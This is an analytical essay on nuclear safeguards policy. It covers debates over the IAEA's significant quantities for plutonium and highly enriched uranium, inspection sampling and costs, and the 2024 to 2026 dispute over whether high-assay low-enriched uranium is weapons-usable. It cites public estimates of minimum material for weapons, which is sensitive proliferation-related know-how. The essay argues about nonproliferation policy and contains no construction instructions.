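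Cochran and Paine also worried about how the public reads the SQ. According to their press release, the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs. They thought that with better techniques it might make five or more. Under their proposed value, the same plutonium would count as eight or nine SQs. A newspaper that equated SQs with bombs would have overstated the threat even by their own estimate, because they had set the SQ low to give inspectors a margin.

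### The evidence for smaller amounts

Cochran told the New York Times that his figures came from his own calculations, government documents and conversations with weapon experts who did not want to be named. Readers could not check much of this, since governments have long kept the minimum amounts secret. The best public evidence was a statement, declassified by the US Department of Energy in February 1994, that 4 kg of plutonium is enough for a nuclear weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this had "all but confirmed" the view that the SQs are too high even for a first weapon. However, the department did not say what kind of state could build a weapon with 4 kg, and it released no such figure for uranium-235.

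Cochran and Paine went well below 4 kg partly because they counted a less powerful weapon than the Hiroshima-sized warhead behind the original 8 kg. The 1 kg value assumes both a more skilled builder and a much smaller explosion. Paine argued that such a weapon would still cause severe blast damage over roughly 40 city blocks. The IAEA's definition supports counting such weapons, because it refers to a nuclear explosive device without setting a minimum power.

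Other American weapon experts disagreed about lowering the values. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government, wanted the plutonium value lowered to "at least" 4 kg and perhaps somewhat less. William Quirk of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory thought a reduction probably made sense if it was economically feasible. Ted Taylor, a former bomb designer at Los Alamos, praised Cochran and Paine for publishing their lower numbers. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design there, called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". He accepted that sophisticated designers could use less material but thought it unclear whether terrorists could.

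Mark's objection does not answer the argument about Japan and Germany, because it concerns a different adversary. But Cochran and Paine invited it by arguing from the abilities of states and then presenting the matter as urgent because of plutonium stolen in Russia. A lower SQ would have done little about those thefts, because the IAEA does not police thieves and does not check all the material in a nuclear-armed state such as Russia.

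### Losses and safety margins

Cochran and Paine called the SQ's allowance for manufacturing losses imprudent because a state could recover much of the lost material. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that much of it is recoverable. It also pointed out that, because of this allowance, the Department of Energy's 4 kg does not translate directly into an SQ of 4 kg.

This dispute accounts for only a small part of the proposed reduction. Cochran said that government spokespersons usually gave 5 to 6 kg of plutonium as the minimum for a simple first weapon, and that the IAEA reached 8 kg by adding an allowance for losses. By his account, the allowance is 2 to 3 kg, so the SQ would fall only to 5 or 6 kg even if a state lost no plutonium. The rest of the reduction to 1 kg depends on the claims about skill and explosive power, and on the margin that Cochran and Paine wanted for diversion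 from several places.

That margin is sensible, but it doesn't lead to any particular number. A state that needs 6 kg could take 3 kg from each of two plants, or 1 kg from each of six. To cover every such case with a single value, the IAEA would have to keep lowering it as countries built more plants. It could instead plan inspections for the country as a whole and coordinate visits to its plants, as its later state-level approaches allow.

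### What the IAEA replied

Bruno Pellaud replied for the IAEA on 13 September 1994, writing that there had been "repeated reviews" of the SQs and other technical parameters since the original analyses. Each time, he said, the agency had considered mass, isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had not found sufficient justification for a change. He did not dispute Cochran and Paine's figures, name or date any of the reviews, or mention whether SAGSI had taken part. His letter is therefore evidence that the IAEA had looked at the question more than once, but not that it had a technical answer to Cochran and Paine.

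Pellaud also made the SQ harder to interpret by including cost. Inspection costs matter when an agency decides how small a loss to look for, but they don't affect whether a state could make an explosive from a given amount of plutonium. In 1977, the US State Department wanted to keep these questions separate. The IAEA's use of cost merges them, although its definition of the SQ mentions only the possibility of making a device. It still used that definition in its implementation report for 2022 (IAEA 2023).

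David Kyd, an IAEA spokesman, was more candid with the Wall Street Journal, which reported him as saying that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. In the words it quoted directly, he conceded only that "weapons-sophisticated countries" could make a bomb with less. He added that the IAEA's member states set the benchmarks and preferred the higher values partly because of cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and he thought this could easily double if it had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels.

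Pellaud also argues that inspectors have some chance of noticing a loss smaller than an SQ. This holds up well in the earlier example of a store with 100 cans of 2 kg each, where inspectors check 44 cans to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. If the state empties only two cans, for 4 kg, the same inspection still has a 69 percent chance of finding one. For a single can the chance is 44 percent. So even if a state needed only 4 kg, it would face a considerable risk of being caught stealing it from such a store. But the argument is much weaker for a large reprocessing plant, where measurement errors leave inspectors with little chance of noticing the loss of even a full SQ.

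### Lower thresholds for other purposes

Several authorities already use smaller amounts than the IAEA's SQs. In 1995, Cochran and Paine reported the US values in the table, except for the department's own 4 kg. The IAEA's physical protection values come from its 2011 recommendations.

| Threshold | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg | The loss that inspectors should detect |
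| US Department of Energy's version of the SQ | 4 kg | – | The department's own analyses |
| US Department of Energy, Category I, metal and similar forms | 2 kg | 5 kg | The strictest protection and accounting |
| US Department of Energy, Category I, other high-grade forms | 6 kg | 20 kg | The strictest protection and accounting |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission formula quantity | 2 kg | 5 kg | The strictest protection and accounting |
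| IAEA physical protection, Category I | 2 kg | 5 kg | The strictest recommended protection |
| Cochran and Paine's proposed SQ | 1 kg | 3 kg | The loss that inspectors should detect |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts different materials together by adding the grams of uranium-235 in HEU to 2.5 times the grams of plutonium and uranium-233. Its strictest rules apply once the total reaches 5,000. A laboratory with 1 kg of plutonium and HEU containing 2.5 kg of uranium-235 would reach this threshold exactly but have only 0.225 SQ.

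A regulator has good reason to require strict protection for amounts well below what a weapon needs, because guards have to stop a theft before it happens and thieves may already have material from elsewhere. The NRC's 2 kg threshold for plutonium therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of an SQ is enough for a bomb. Guarding 2 kg is also easier than accounting for it, since a guard can protect that amount without anyone measuring the plant's yearly throughput to within 2 kg. The IAEA can thus, without contradicting itself, use 2 kg when it advises governments on protection and 8 kg when it checks on those governments.

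The Department of Energy's 4 kg is harder to reconcile with the SQ because the department uses the same term. *DOE* (2021), by Savannah River Site Watch, a group that monitors American nuclear sites, quotes a Los Alamos report that also attributes the difference to assumptions about the adversary. The quoted sentence does not specify those assumptions. Both values could be right if the department assumes an experienced weapon builder and the IAEA assumes a beginner. But if a capable state without nuclear weapons could also build a device with 4 kg, the possibility of a device "cannot be excluded" at that amount, and the IAEA's value conflicts with the agency's own definition.

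The department also raises its Category I threshold for plutonium from 2 kg to 6 kg when the material is in a form that needs more work before use, such as an oxide or a solution. The IAEA keeps the SQ at 8 kg for all these forms and accounts for the extra work in its conversion times. Comparing only the kilograms therefore leaves out part of the IAEA's judgment about how close a material is to a weapon.

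### The fuel plant example

Cochran and Paine described a small plant to show what a lower SQ would require. The plant makes mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and handles about 700 kg of plutonium a year. About 15 kg of that does not end up in the fuel, apparently because it stays in sealed, remotely operated equipment. The operator can measure this plutonium only indirectly, to within about 10 percent.

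The uncertainty therefore grows by about 1.5 kg a year, reaching 7.5 kg after five years, when 75 kg has built up in the equipment. Cochran and Paine assumed that the IAEA would become seriously concerned only at about this point, when the uncertainty approached one SQ. If the SQ were 1 kg, the uncertainty would approach it within the first year, and inspectors would have to ask the operator to shut down the plant, clean out the equipment and measure what was there. Waiting another four years would let the uncertainty grow enough to hide what Cochran and Paine counted as six more bombs' worth of plutonium.

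Their test is lenient, because inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm need an uncertainty of less than a third of that loss. The last column of the table applies this stricter standard, treating the 10 percent as one standard deviation and ignoring all other errors.

| SQ for plutonium | Time until the uncertainty equals one SQ | Time until inspectors can no longer reliably detect the loss of one SQ |
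|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 64 months | 19 months |
| 4 kg | 32 months | 10 months |
| 1 kg | 8 months | 2.4 months |

With an SQ of 1 kg, the plant would need a clean-out about every ten weeks to meet the stricter standard. Cochran and Paine wanted inspectors to notice a diversion within one to three weeks, so even that would be too slow for them. An operator could hardly run a plant that stopped so often. The alternative is to measure the held-up plutonium much more accurately while the plant is running. Lowering the SQ would show much sooner that inspectors lacked a way to do this, though it would not by itself provide one.

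The industry saw the proposal as an attack on the use of plutonium. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told the New York Times that "the hidden agenda is to shut down the reprocessing industry". She said companies would have to refit all their facilities to measure smaller quantities, at a cost nobody would pay. Cochran did think the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce, but he argued that as long as companies used it, safeguards had to be adequate to protect it. His motives do not affect the arithmetic of the fuel plant. Meigs's estimate of the cost, if correct, suggests that some plants could not meet a strict standard at a price their owners would accept.

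Meigs also said that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. That is weak evidence for the existing SQs, because inspectors might not have noticed a diversion. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that Iraq had reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in violation of its safeguards agreement.

### Would half the quantity mean twice the inspections?

Moore estimated in 2025 that if the IAEA lowered the SQ for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, because inspectors must come often enough to prevent a state from diverting an SQ between visits. The doubling holds where plutonium builds up at a steady rate. A reactor that produces 1 kg a year takes eight years to produce 8 kg and four years to produce 4 kg. The fuel plant would likewise need clean-outs twice as often with a 4 kg SQ.

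Moore's rule does not work for a store that already contains many SQs, because a state could remove 8 kg or 4 kg in a single night and no schedule of visits can prevent that. The IAEA's glossary, which Cochran quotes, bases the frequency of inspections on the timeliness goals, so inspectors are supposed to visit a store of separated plutonium every month whether the SQ is 8 kg or 4 kg.

Halving the SQ would give inspectors more work on each visit. The table shows how many cans they would have to check in the store with 100 cans of 2 kg each.

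| Required chance of detection | Cans to check, SQ of 8 kg | Cans to check, SQ of 4 kg | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6 | 11 | 83 percent |
| 50 percent | 16 | 30 | 88 percent |
| 90 percent | 44 | 69 | 57 percent |

The number of measurements would thus nearly double at the two lower levels. Costs would rise proportionally less, because the number of visits would stay the same. Moore's estimate is a reasonable warning about cost, but it does not hold as a rule for how often inspectors would need to visit.

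A lower SQ could also lead to more visits in two other ways. The Office of Technology Assessment expected more frequent inspections at several small facilities in states that do not yet have one SQ. A state whose only store holds 6 kg of plutonium has less than one SQ today and would have one and a half at the lower value. Cochran also noted that substantially lower SQs could significantly change the estimated conversion times. If a state could convert a smaller quantity sooner, the IAEA might have to shorten its timeliness goals. But the state would still have to carry out every step, so halving the amount need not halve the time. The IAEA already accepts a detection goal for metal that is longer than the conversion time, so it would not necessarily shorten its goals if the estimate fell somewhat.

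More visits would hardly help at large reprocessing plants. If the SQ were halved, the smallest loss that the yearly accounts can reliably reveal at a plant processing 800 tonnes of fuel a year would rise from about 33 SQs to about 66, although the amount of plutonium would stay the same. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a lower SQ would require new techniques at these plants, such as near-real-time accounting, and that even these might not be enough.

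Lowering the SQ would affect how the IAEA judges its own performance. When the agency evaluated its safeguards in 2000, it gave more weight to the quantity part of the inspection goal than to timeliness, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank (FDD 2017). The quantity part depends directly on the SQ, so a lower value would make it harder to meet even if inspectors did the same work.

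For states with their own inspection plans, the effect is harder to predict. In a report to its General Conference, the IAEA said it bases the frequency and intensity of safeguards activities on performance targets, of which the SQ is only one element. The agency could halve the SQ and accept a lower probability of detection, leaving its inspectors with much the same work. In the store with 100 cans, it could go on checking 44 of them and report a 69 percent chance of detecting the loss of 4 kg. Inspectors would be no more likely to detect a theft, but governments would have a clearer idea of the odds of detection.

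### One value for different materials

In a 2016 article in the Nonproliferation Review, Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the SQs with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the present SQs may leave some materials under-regulated while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. Unlike Cochran and Paine's argument, theirs could justify raising some values as well as lowering others. The IAEA could then pay for stricter inspections of some materials with savings elsewhere. Goddard and colleagues acknowledged that their suggestions had drawbacks.

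The IAEA applies the same significant quantity, 8 kg, to almost all plutonium. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes, which make the material less attractive for weapons. Plutonium counts as weapons-grade if it contains no more than 7 percent plutonium-240, and as reactor-grade if it contains 19 percent or more. But American officials announced in 1977 that the United States had successfully tested a device made from what was then called reactor-grade plutonium. The IAEA therefore exempts only plutonium with at least 80 percent plutonium-238.

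The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics* accepts that reactor-grade plutonium is a risk, but argues that the dispute over it has distracted from material better suited to weapons. A state planning a diversion would presumably prefer low burn-up plutonium, which the IAEA does not inspect more strictly. In late 1996, safeguarded spent fuel from light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, contained about 157 tonnes of plutonium. About 0.8 tonnes of it, or 100 SQs, had very low burn-up, and another 4.2 tonnes had fairly low burn-up. Most of this came from damaged fuel and from the first fuel loaded into new reactors, which operators remove early.

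The Australians proposed raising the required probability of detecting a diversion of such plutonium by one level, from 20 to 50 percent or from 50 to 90 percent, rather than reducing the SQ. They also wanted to cut the time allowed for detection from three months to one while the plutonium was still in spent fuel. This fuel is less radioactive than ordinary spent fuel, so a state might be able to process it faster. Cameras that sent pictures to the IAEA daily could replace many of the additional visits.

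Low burn-up material made up only about 3 percent of the plutonium in that fuel, so the extra work would have been modest. In the example of the 100 cans, raising the probability of detection from 20 to 50 percent increases the sample from 6 to 16. If inspectors had to do this for 3 percent of their measurements, their total would rise by about 5 percent. Halving the SQ for all plutonium would add far more work, much of it on material that a state would be less likely to choose.

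Some experts objected that treating the grades differently would make reactor-grade plutonium look harmless and lead to pressure for weaker controls on it. The Australians replied that treating one grade more strictly does not require treating another less strictly, and they did not propose any relaxation. Their reply is logically sound, but the concern is political, since operators who had to spend more on one kind of plutonium might well ask to spend less on the rest. The Australians themselves considered a six-month goal for fuel with very high burn-up, but found it hard to justify because its radiation is not different enough from that of ordinary spent fuel to slow a state down much.

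### Why the values have stayed

The IAEA has considered changes to its technical parameters without making them. According to the Australians, it considered a two-week detection goal for unirradiated plutonium metal but did not introduce one. In his 1994 letter, Pellaud promised that the agency would study the technical, legal and financial effects of changing its parameters as part of a wider reform, and submit a proposal to the Board of Governors in March 1995. The board approved new measures that year, mainly to help inspectors find undeclared activities, but the SQs for plutonium and HEU did not change.

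The agency had good reason to choose those priorities, because a smaller SQ would not have revealed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that lowering the SQ would be the best use of additional money, because the extra inspections would mostly be at declared sites in the countries with the largest nuclear programmes. The IAEA already spent much of its effort in Japan, Germany and Canada. Its statute forbids discrimination between members, so it could not easily apply a lower SQ only to the countries that worried people most.

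Some resistance also came from the states with those large programmes. James Larrimore helped write the Safeguards Criteria in the late 1980s and later led the group that revised them. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, he recalls that member states kept pressing for greater efficiency, especially those with large nuclear programmes that felt inspectors visited them too often. A lower SQ would have increased such a state's contribution to the IAEA and caused more disruption at its own plants.

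The sums were small compared with national budgets. In 1994 the United States contributed $18.9 million to safeguards through its regular dues, so doubling the costs would have added about that much each year. But since 1985 the members had held the safeguards budget to almost no growth beyond inflation, while the agency took on more countries and facilities. Many members also expected any increase for safeguards to come with an equal increase in technical assistance, which helps countries use nuclear technology. The United States was reluctant to press for lower values mainly because they would require more resources. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that lowering the SQ without giving the IAEA more money would weaken existing safeguards.

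Budget pressure has continued. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that the agency must become more efficient to remain effective while its regular budget is flat. With a flat budget, an inspectorate's director has little to gain from proposing a lower SQ. The agency would have to find more money or report missing its goals more often, and critics would ask why it had defended the old value for so long.

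Cost explains why governments have kept the values, but it is a weaker justification for keeping them. Governments could have published a lower estimate of how much plutonium a capable state needs for a weapon, while keeping 8 kg as the loss that inspectors can afford to look for. Publishing the estimate would have cost little, but it would have shown that the IAEA might miss the loss of enough plutonium for a weapon.

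In 2009 Larrimore proposed less drastic changes to several safeguards parameters, including a different timeliness goal for low-enriched uranium in some states and new definitions of natural uranium and plutonium types in others. He wanted the IAEA to treat different situations differently without discriminating between countries. More than a decade later, he wrote that his suggestions "could still be taken up".

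## The dispute over uranium enriched to just below 20 percent

Many companies designing new kinds of reactor want to fuel them with uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, in amounts far larger than research reactors needed. This fuel is a form of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent. The IAEA classes HALEU as indirect-use material, like ordinary reactor fuel. In June 2024 five researchers in the United States, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, argued in the journal *Science* that much of it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. Their critics dispute the physics, the cost of the proposed remedy, and whether the burden of proof lay with the industry or its opponents.

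### Fuel by the tonne

Reactor designers like HALEU because more uranium-235 makes almost every design problem easier. Very small reactors lose so many neutrons that some need HALEU just to start a chain reaction. Kemp and colleagues explain that most designers choose 19.75 percent because governments discourage anything higher. The National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023) found that most advanced reactor designs would use HALEU. According to figures Lyman gave Maize in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, TerraPower's 345-megawatt Natrium reactor will use fuel averaging 18.5 percent. Oklo's much smaller Aurora will use 19.75 percent.

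In 2024 the American government was funding more than ten reactor designs, with cores that would each hold from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, had asked the government in 2018 to make more than a hundred tons available each year by the late 2020s. The 30-megawatt research reactor in Glaser's model would need more than 700 years to use 100 tonnes. At 19.75 percent enrichment, 100 tonnes is about 263 of the IAEA's significant quantities (SQs).

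Congress responded in 2020 by directing the Department of Energy to share HALEU with private companies. It has since provided $700 million for civilian supplies of HALEU and another $2.72 billion to subsidise low-enriched uranium, including HALEU. The department also offered up to $4 billion toward two demonstration reactors, one of them Natrium. Britain announced subsidies for HALEU production in January 2024.

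Production has been slow to follow. Stein, in *Why Billions for Uranium Enrichment Still Won't Deliver Nuclear Fuel*, argues that the American company Centrus has shown it can make HALEU on a pilot scale, but that nobody has placed the long-term orders that would justify large plants. Some orders are now arriving. In July 2026 the US government conditionally promised HALEU for a NASA mission to Mars and for a small reactor that Radiant Industries is building for the Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026) reports that in September Centrus agreed to supply HALEU to Antares, another reactor developer, starting by the end of the decade. Most of the fuel in dispute therefore does not exist yet, and governments could still change the rules before companies build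 reactors around it.

### The argument for a lower limit

Kemp and colleagues explain that ordinary power-reactor fuel is a poor source of weapon material because, at 3 to 5 percent enrichment, it cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only a handful of countries control the technology to enrich it further. Suppliers can therefore sell it widely without giving their customers the means to make a bomb. If a state could make a bomb from HALEU as delivered, it would not need an enrichment plant, and the suppliers' control over enrichment would not stop it.

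The case that a state could make a weapon with uranium enriched to just below 20 percent relies partly on old official opinions. In 1954, Lawrence Hafstad declared uranium safe in any amount only if it was enriched to no more than 10 percent. Thirty years later, J. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, told Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in weapons.

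They also made their own estimate, using open-source data and a simple formula for explosive yield from the wartime bomb programme. They concluded that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred kilograms to about 1,000 kg at 19.75 percent could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. The estimate is rough because the exact values of some constants in the formula come from classified tests, so the researchers had to approximate them.

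They acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that a single reactor would pose serious security concerns "if the weapons usability of HALEU is borne out". Lyman's employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, was less careful, announcing in its press release *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) that HALEU "can be used directly to make nuclear weapons".

If the estimate is right, many of the planned reactors would each hold enough HALEU for a weapon, so a thief or a government would need the fuel from only one of them. The American exemption for uranium below 20 percent suited research reactors that each held too little for a weapon.

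Kemp and colleagues also changed the assumption about what an adversary could do. They argued that information and software useful for designing weapons had spread around the world, and that governments should therefore pay more attention to materials they once considered marginal. Cochran and Paine had made much the same argument about plutonium in 1994. The claim is plausible, but the article does not show how much the new tools would help a particular state or group design a type of weapon that no country is publicly known to have tested.

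They recommended keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent. If companies kept using higher enrichments, they wanted to reclassify amounts large enough for a weapon from Category II to Category I, which requires the strictest protection. They also asked Congress to have the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, commission a new study by experts at the weapons laboratories. Because the department was funding much of HALEU's development, they wanted independent experts with security clearances to review the study and publish a summary.

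Their most alarming claim was that countries with HALEU could be "only days away from a bomb". This does not apply to an ordinary country that has bought a reactor. Even the IAEA's shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium (HEU) metal, assumes that the state has already prepared everything else, and some HALEU fuels would be harder to process.

### Whether such a weapon is practical

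Cosgrove and Read gave the most detailed reply in August 2024, in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They doubted that the formula was valid for HALEU, because it was devised for very different material and their approximate simulations suggested that HALEU would behave too differently. They also pointed out that the formula, if one ignored its limits, would predict a large explosion from uranium enriched to only 6 percent.

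Kemp and colleagues consider uranium enriched to 6 percent impractical for weapons because a builder would need far too much of it. Their 12 percent limit must therefore depend partly on a judgment about how large and heavy a practical weapon can be, and the formula cannot supply that judgment. This objection weakens their estimate but does not support 20 percent as the right limit.

The two sides also read Mark's testimony differently. Cosgrove and Read quote him as saying that it was "possible on paper to imagine" an explosion at 10 percent, but that the penalties in weapon design would be "quite tremendous". He warned against treating uranium as safe on one side of a line and dangerous on the other. He supported considering 50 percent enriched fuel for research reactors, when the proposal before Congress was for 20 percent. His testimony supports the claim that 20 percent is not a physical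 boundary, but he evidently thought a weapon near the lower end of the range would be extremely difficult to make.

Lyman has since cited a similar official view. His 2025 conference paper, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, says that public reports from American national laboratories call the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical but not impossible. That is weaker than the claim in *Science* that uranium above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, but it still contradicts the belief that uranium below 20 percent is unusable. A material whose direct use in weapons is "not impossible" arguably even meets the IAEA's standard for direct-use material.

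Both sides appeal to the American test of reactor-grade plutonium. Kemp and colleagues argue that the test suggests weapon builders could overcome one of HALEU's main technical drawbacks, since the same drawback is much worse in that plutonium. Cosgrove and Read reply that governments know such plutonium works in a weapon and still accept the risk, because eliminating that risk would probably mean giving up uranium-fuelled nuclear power. They conclude that governments could also accept a less certain risk from HALEU.

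But governments accept the risk from plutonium under much stricter rules. The IAEA treats plutonium as direct-use material and recommends Category I protection for 2 kg or more. It does neither for HALEU, whatever the quantity. The comparison therefore supports using HALEU, but also supports guarding and inspecting it more closely than ordinary reactor fuel.

### What a cap would cost

Cosgrove and Read were at least as troubled by the economics. Kemp and colleagues had claimed in a single sentence that many reactor designs could go ahead with "only modest economic consequences", citing a workshop report on microreactors. Microreactors typically produce 1 to 10 megawatts of electricity, compared with up to 1,600 for a large conventional plant. Cosgrove and Read found little in the report about enrichment beyond an argument that microreactors would do better with cheaper fuel enriched to below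 roughly 10 percent. That argument does not cover larger reactors of other types.

They described two families of reactor that a cap would affect. The first uses TRISO fuel, tiny uranium spheres in protective coatings that withstand very high temperatures. These reactors could supply heat to industry and cool themselves without electricity in an accident. The larger ones should be able to run on uranium enriched to below 10 percent, but the smaller ones could not.

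The proposed cap would affect fast reactors, which do not slow down their neutrons, more severely, because those that run on uranium need an enrichment above 12 percent to sustain a chain reaction. Natrium, one of the two reactors the government chose to demonstrate, is a fast reactor, so the cap would rule out its planned fuel. Designers could use plutonium instead, but Cosgrove and Read doubted that this would reduce the overall proliferation risk. They have a good point, because separated plutonium is usable in a weapon in much smaller amounts. Glaser found a milder version of the same problem in research reactors, where lower enrichment meant more plutonium in the spent fuel.

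Cosgrove and Read treated the sentence about modest consequences as a claim about a ban, but it referred to a 10 to 12 percent threshold for Category I protection. Under such a threshold, Natrium's owners could keep their fuel if they paid for stronger security. Cosgrove and Read do not discuss that option, and neither side estimates its cost, although it is the more likely compromise.

### Who has to prove what

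In an open letter of 3 September 2024, the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, objected mainly to how Kemp and colleagues wanted to change the rules. The society's president, Lisa Marshall, wrote that the article presented no new information that warranted a change. She thought the existing system had proved itself, because research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion.

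That record shows only that safeguards coped with small quantities of HALEU, which is undisputed. For about twenty of those years, HEU was the standard fuel for research reactors supplied by the United States, and the reactors that later used HALEU held relatively little of it. A state would have had to collect fuel from several reactors to obtain the amounts now in dispute.

The letter made a stronger case about the technical difficulties. It noted that turning HALEU into a working explosive would be complex, and claimed that it would be impossible with certain types of fuel. But it also wrongly accused the paper of calling any uranium weapons-usable if it had a finite critical mass, meaning that enough of it could sustain a fast chain reaction. That test would put the limit at about 6 percent, and the paper put it at about 12.

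The authors answered in the magazine *Nuclear News* in November 2024. In January 2025 Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel also replied to Marshall in *Science*, where she had repeated her objections. As Maize quotes them, they wrote that the existing standards date from a time when only research reactors used HALEU, and in small quantities. They argued that power reactors would use amounts relevant to weapons, so governments should re-examine the standards and adjust them if necessary.

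The two sides would still disagree even if they agreed on the publicly known physics. The society assumes that a rule should stand until critics produce evidence against it. The authors assume that a rule made for small quantities is a poor guide to large ones, and that anyone who wants to use HALEU by the tonne should first have to show that it is safe. Their position is more convincing as an argument for a study, because a rule that has worked for small quantities still has to be checked before it is applied to large ones.

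Kemp and colleagues are less convincing when they argue for a particular answer. They wrote that a key outcome of the study should be a lower enrichment limit. Cosgrove and Read, like the American Nuclear Society, rightly objected that this decided the result in advance. Kemp and colleagues could have defended a temporary limit as a precaution until the study was complete, but the study's conclusion should have been left open, since the present limit might prove adequate.

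Secrecy makes the burden of proof unusually important in this dispute, because whichever side has to prove its case may be unable to do so in public. Cosgrove and Read thought that without classified information it was nearly impossible to quantify how hard such a weapon would be to make. The society went further and questioned why experts with security clearances would discuss the subject publicly if their claims were true. Outsiders will have to judge a study largely by who commissioned it and who was allowed to check the work, so the proposed independent review matters.

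The two sides also disagreed about whether the United States should act alone. The American Nuclear Society wanted any new definition of weapons-usable material to come from international cooperation and consultation with the IAEA. The society's opponents replied that each state is responsible for its own nuclear security and that the United States had set standards first in the past, including the original limits on HALEU exports. They are right about guards and fences, which Washington can require at American plants without anyone's consent, but the society is right about the IAEA's categories, because a new American definition would not change how inspectors count uranium in other countries.

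### The study that the NNSA promised

On 2 January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, responded in a letter to *Science* that the agency had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU and was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies. In the statement published by the NNSA (2025), she listed reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors in judging the risk; the 20 percent line takes account only of enrichment.

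Hruby said that all the published articles had recommended an NNSA risk evaluation. This overstated the position of the American Nuclear Society, which had agreed that the risks deserved careful consideration and deferred to the NNSA on the weapons question, but had not asked for a study. Kemp welcomed her announcement and said that the National Academies would need to look at every advanced type of fuel and at unusual weapon concepts.

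Hruby left office later that month with the change of administration. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel co-founded, reported in a post, *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, that there were signs the study would go ahead, but it wondered whether her successor would be as open to the subject. President Trump chose Brandon Williams, a former member of Congress, to succeed her. By October 2026 neither the NNSA nor the National Academies appeared to have announced that the study had started, finished or been cancelled.

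A published study might not settle the question either, because the NNSA's reports on the subject are, according to Hruby, largely classified. Kemp and colleagues considered the matter urgent because companies needed to know the risks before designing their reactors. Each new fuel contract also makes a later cap more expensive and gives the government that subsidised the fuel another reason not to impose one.

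### Protection at American plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already acknowledged part of the problem in 2023, when it said that plants with Category II material might need extra security measures because of current threats and a "changing understanding of the risks" of HALEU. Such measures could strengthen protection without moving HALEU into Category I.

Lyman proposed a more definite rule in his 2025 paper, under which regulators would protect HALEU much like Category I material once it contained about 20 kg of uranium-235. That amount is found in about 100 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, or 200 kg at 10 percent. His threshold is four times the 5 kg at which HEU enters Category I, which reflects HALEU's lower usefulness in a weapon. It is also well below the several hundred kilograms that he and his co-authors had named in *Science*. The two figures are not necessarily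 inconsistent, since regulators also set other protection thresholds well below the amount needed for a weapon.

Nearly all the power reactors in the dispute would exceed 100 kg, so Lyman's rule would require Category I protection for most of the industry. Small users, such as a laboratory with 50 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent (less than 10 kg of uranium-235), would keep their present status. A cap on enrichment, by contrast, would forbid a company to use even a small amount of such fuel in a power reactor.

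The NRC has since turned most of its attention to speeding up approvals. In May 2025 an executive order told it to revise its regulations wholesale. The *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports advanced reactors, counts eight proposals with comment periods in July and August 2026 alone. Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, said that a proposed overhaul of reactor licensing would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The magazine lists eight parts of the federal nuclear regulations that the overhaul would change. The list does not include Part 73, which contains the rules on physical protection.

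A separate June 2026 proposal covers plants that make and handle advanced fuel. Edwards (2026), in *Proposed NRC Rule Seeks to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Tech Deployment*, reports that it includes revised security requirements. These might affect how companies guard HALEU, but the subjects she lists for comment do not include a stricter category for it. The commission says it will maintain rigorous safety standards. The general direction of its proposals makes a much more expensive protection rule less likely, though they do not show that it has rejected Lyman's argument.

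### A limit on enrichment without a limit on quantity

Whether a state or a group of thieves could use uranium directly in a weapon depends on its enrichment and quantity. Hafstad's 1954 rule limited both. Without the cap on quantity, the 20 percent line depended on research reactors being small, although nobody had written this condition into the rule.

The condition has changed, but the rule has not. Kemp and colleagues think this is why the industry's request for more than a hundred tons a year caused so little concern in 2018. Generations of nuclear professionals had come to treat the legal division at 20 percent as the physical boundary between usable and unusable uranium. A company that orders ten tonnes at 19.75 percent complies with the enrichment limit just as a university that orders ten kilograms does, so nothing in the rule prompts an official to look again.

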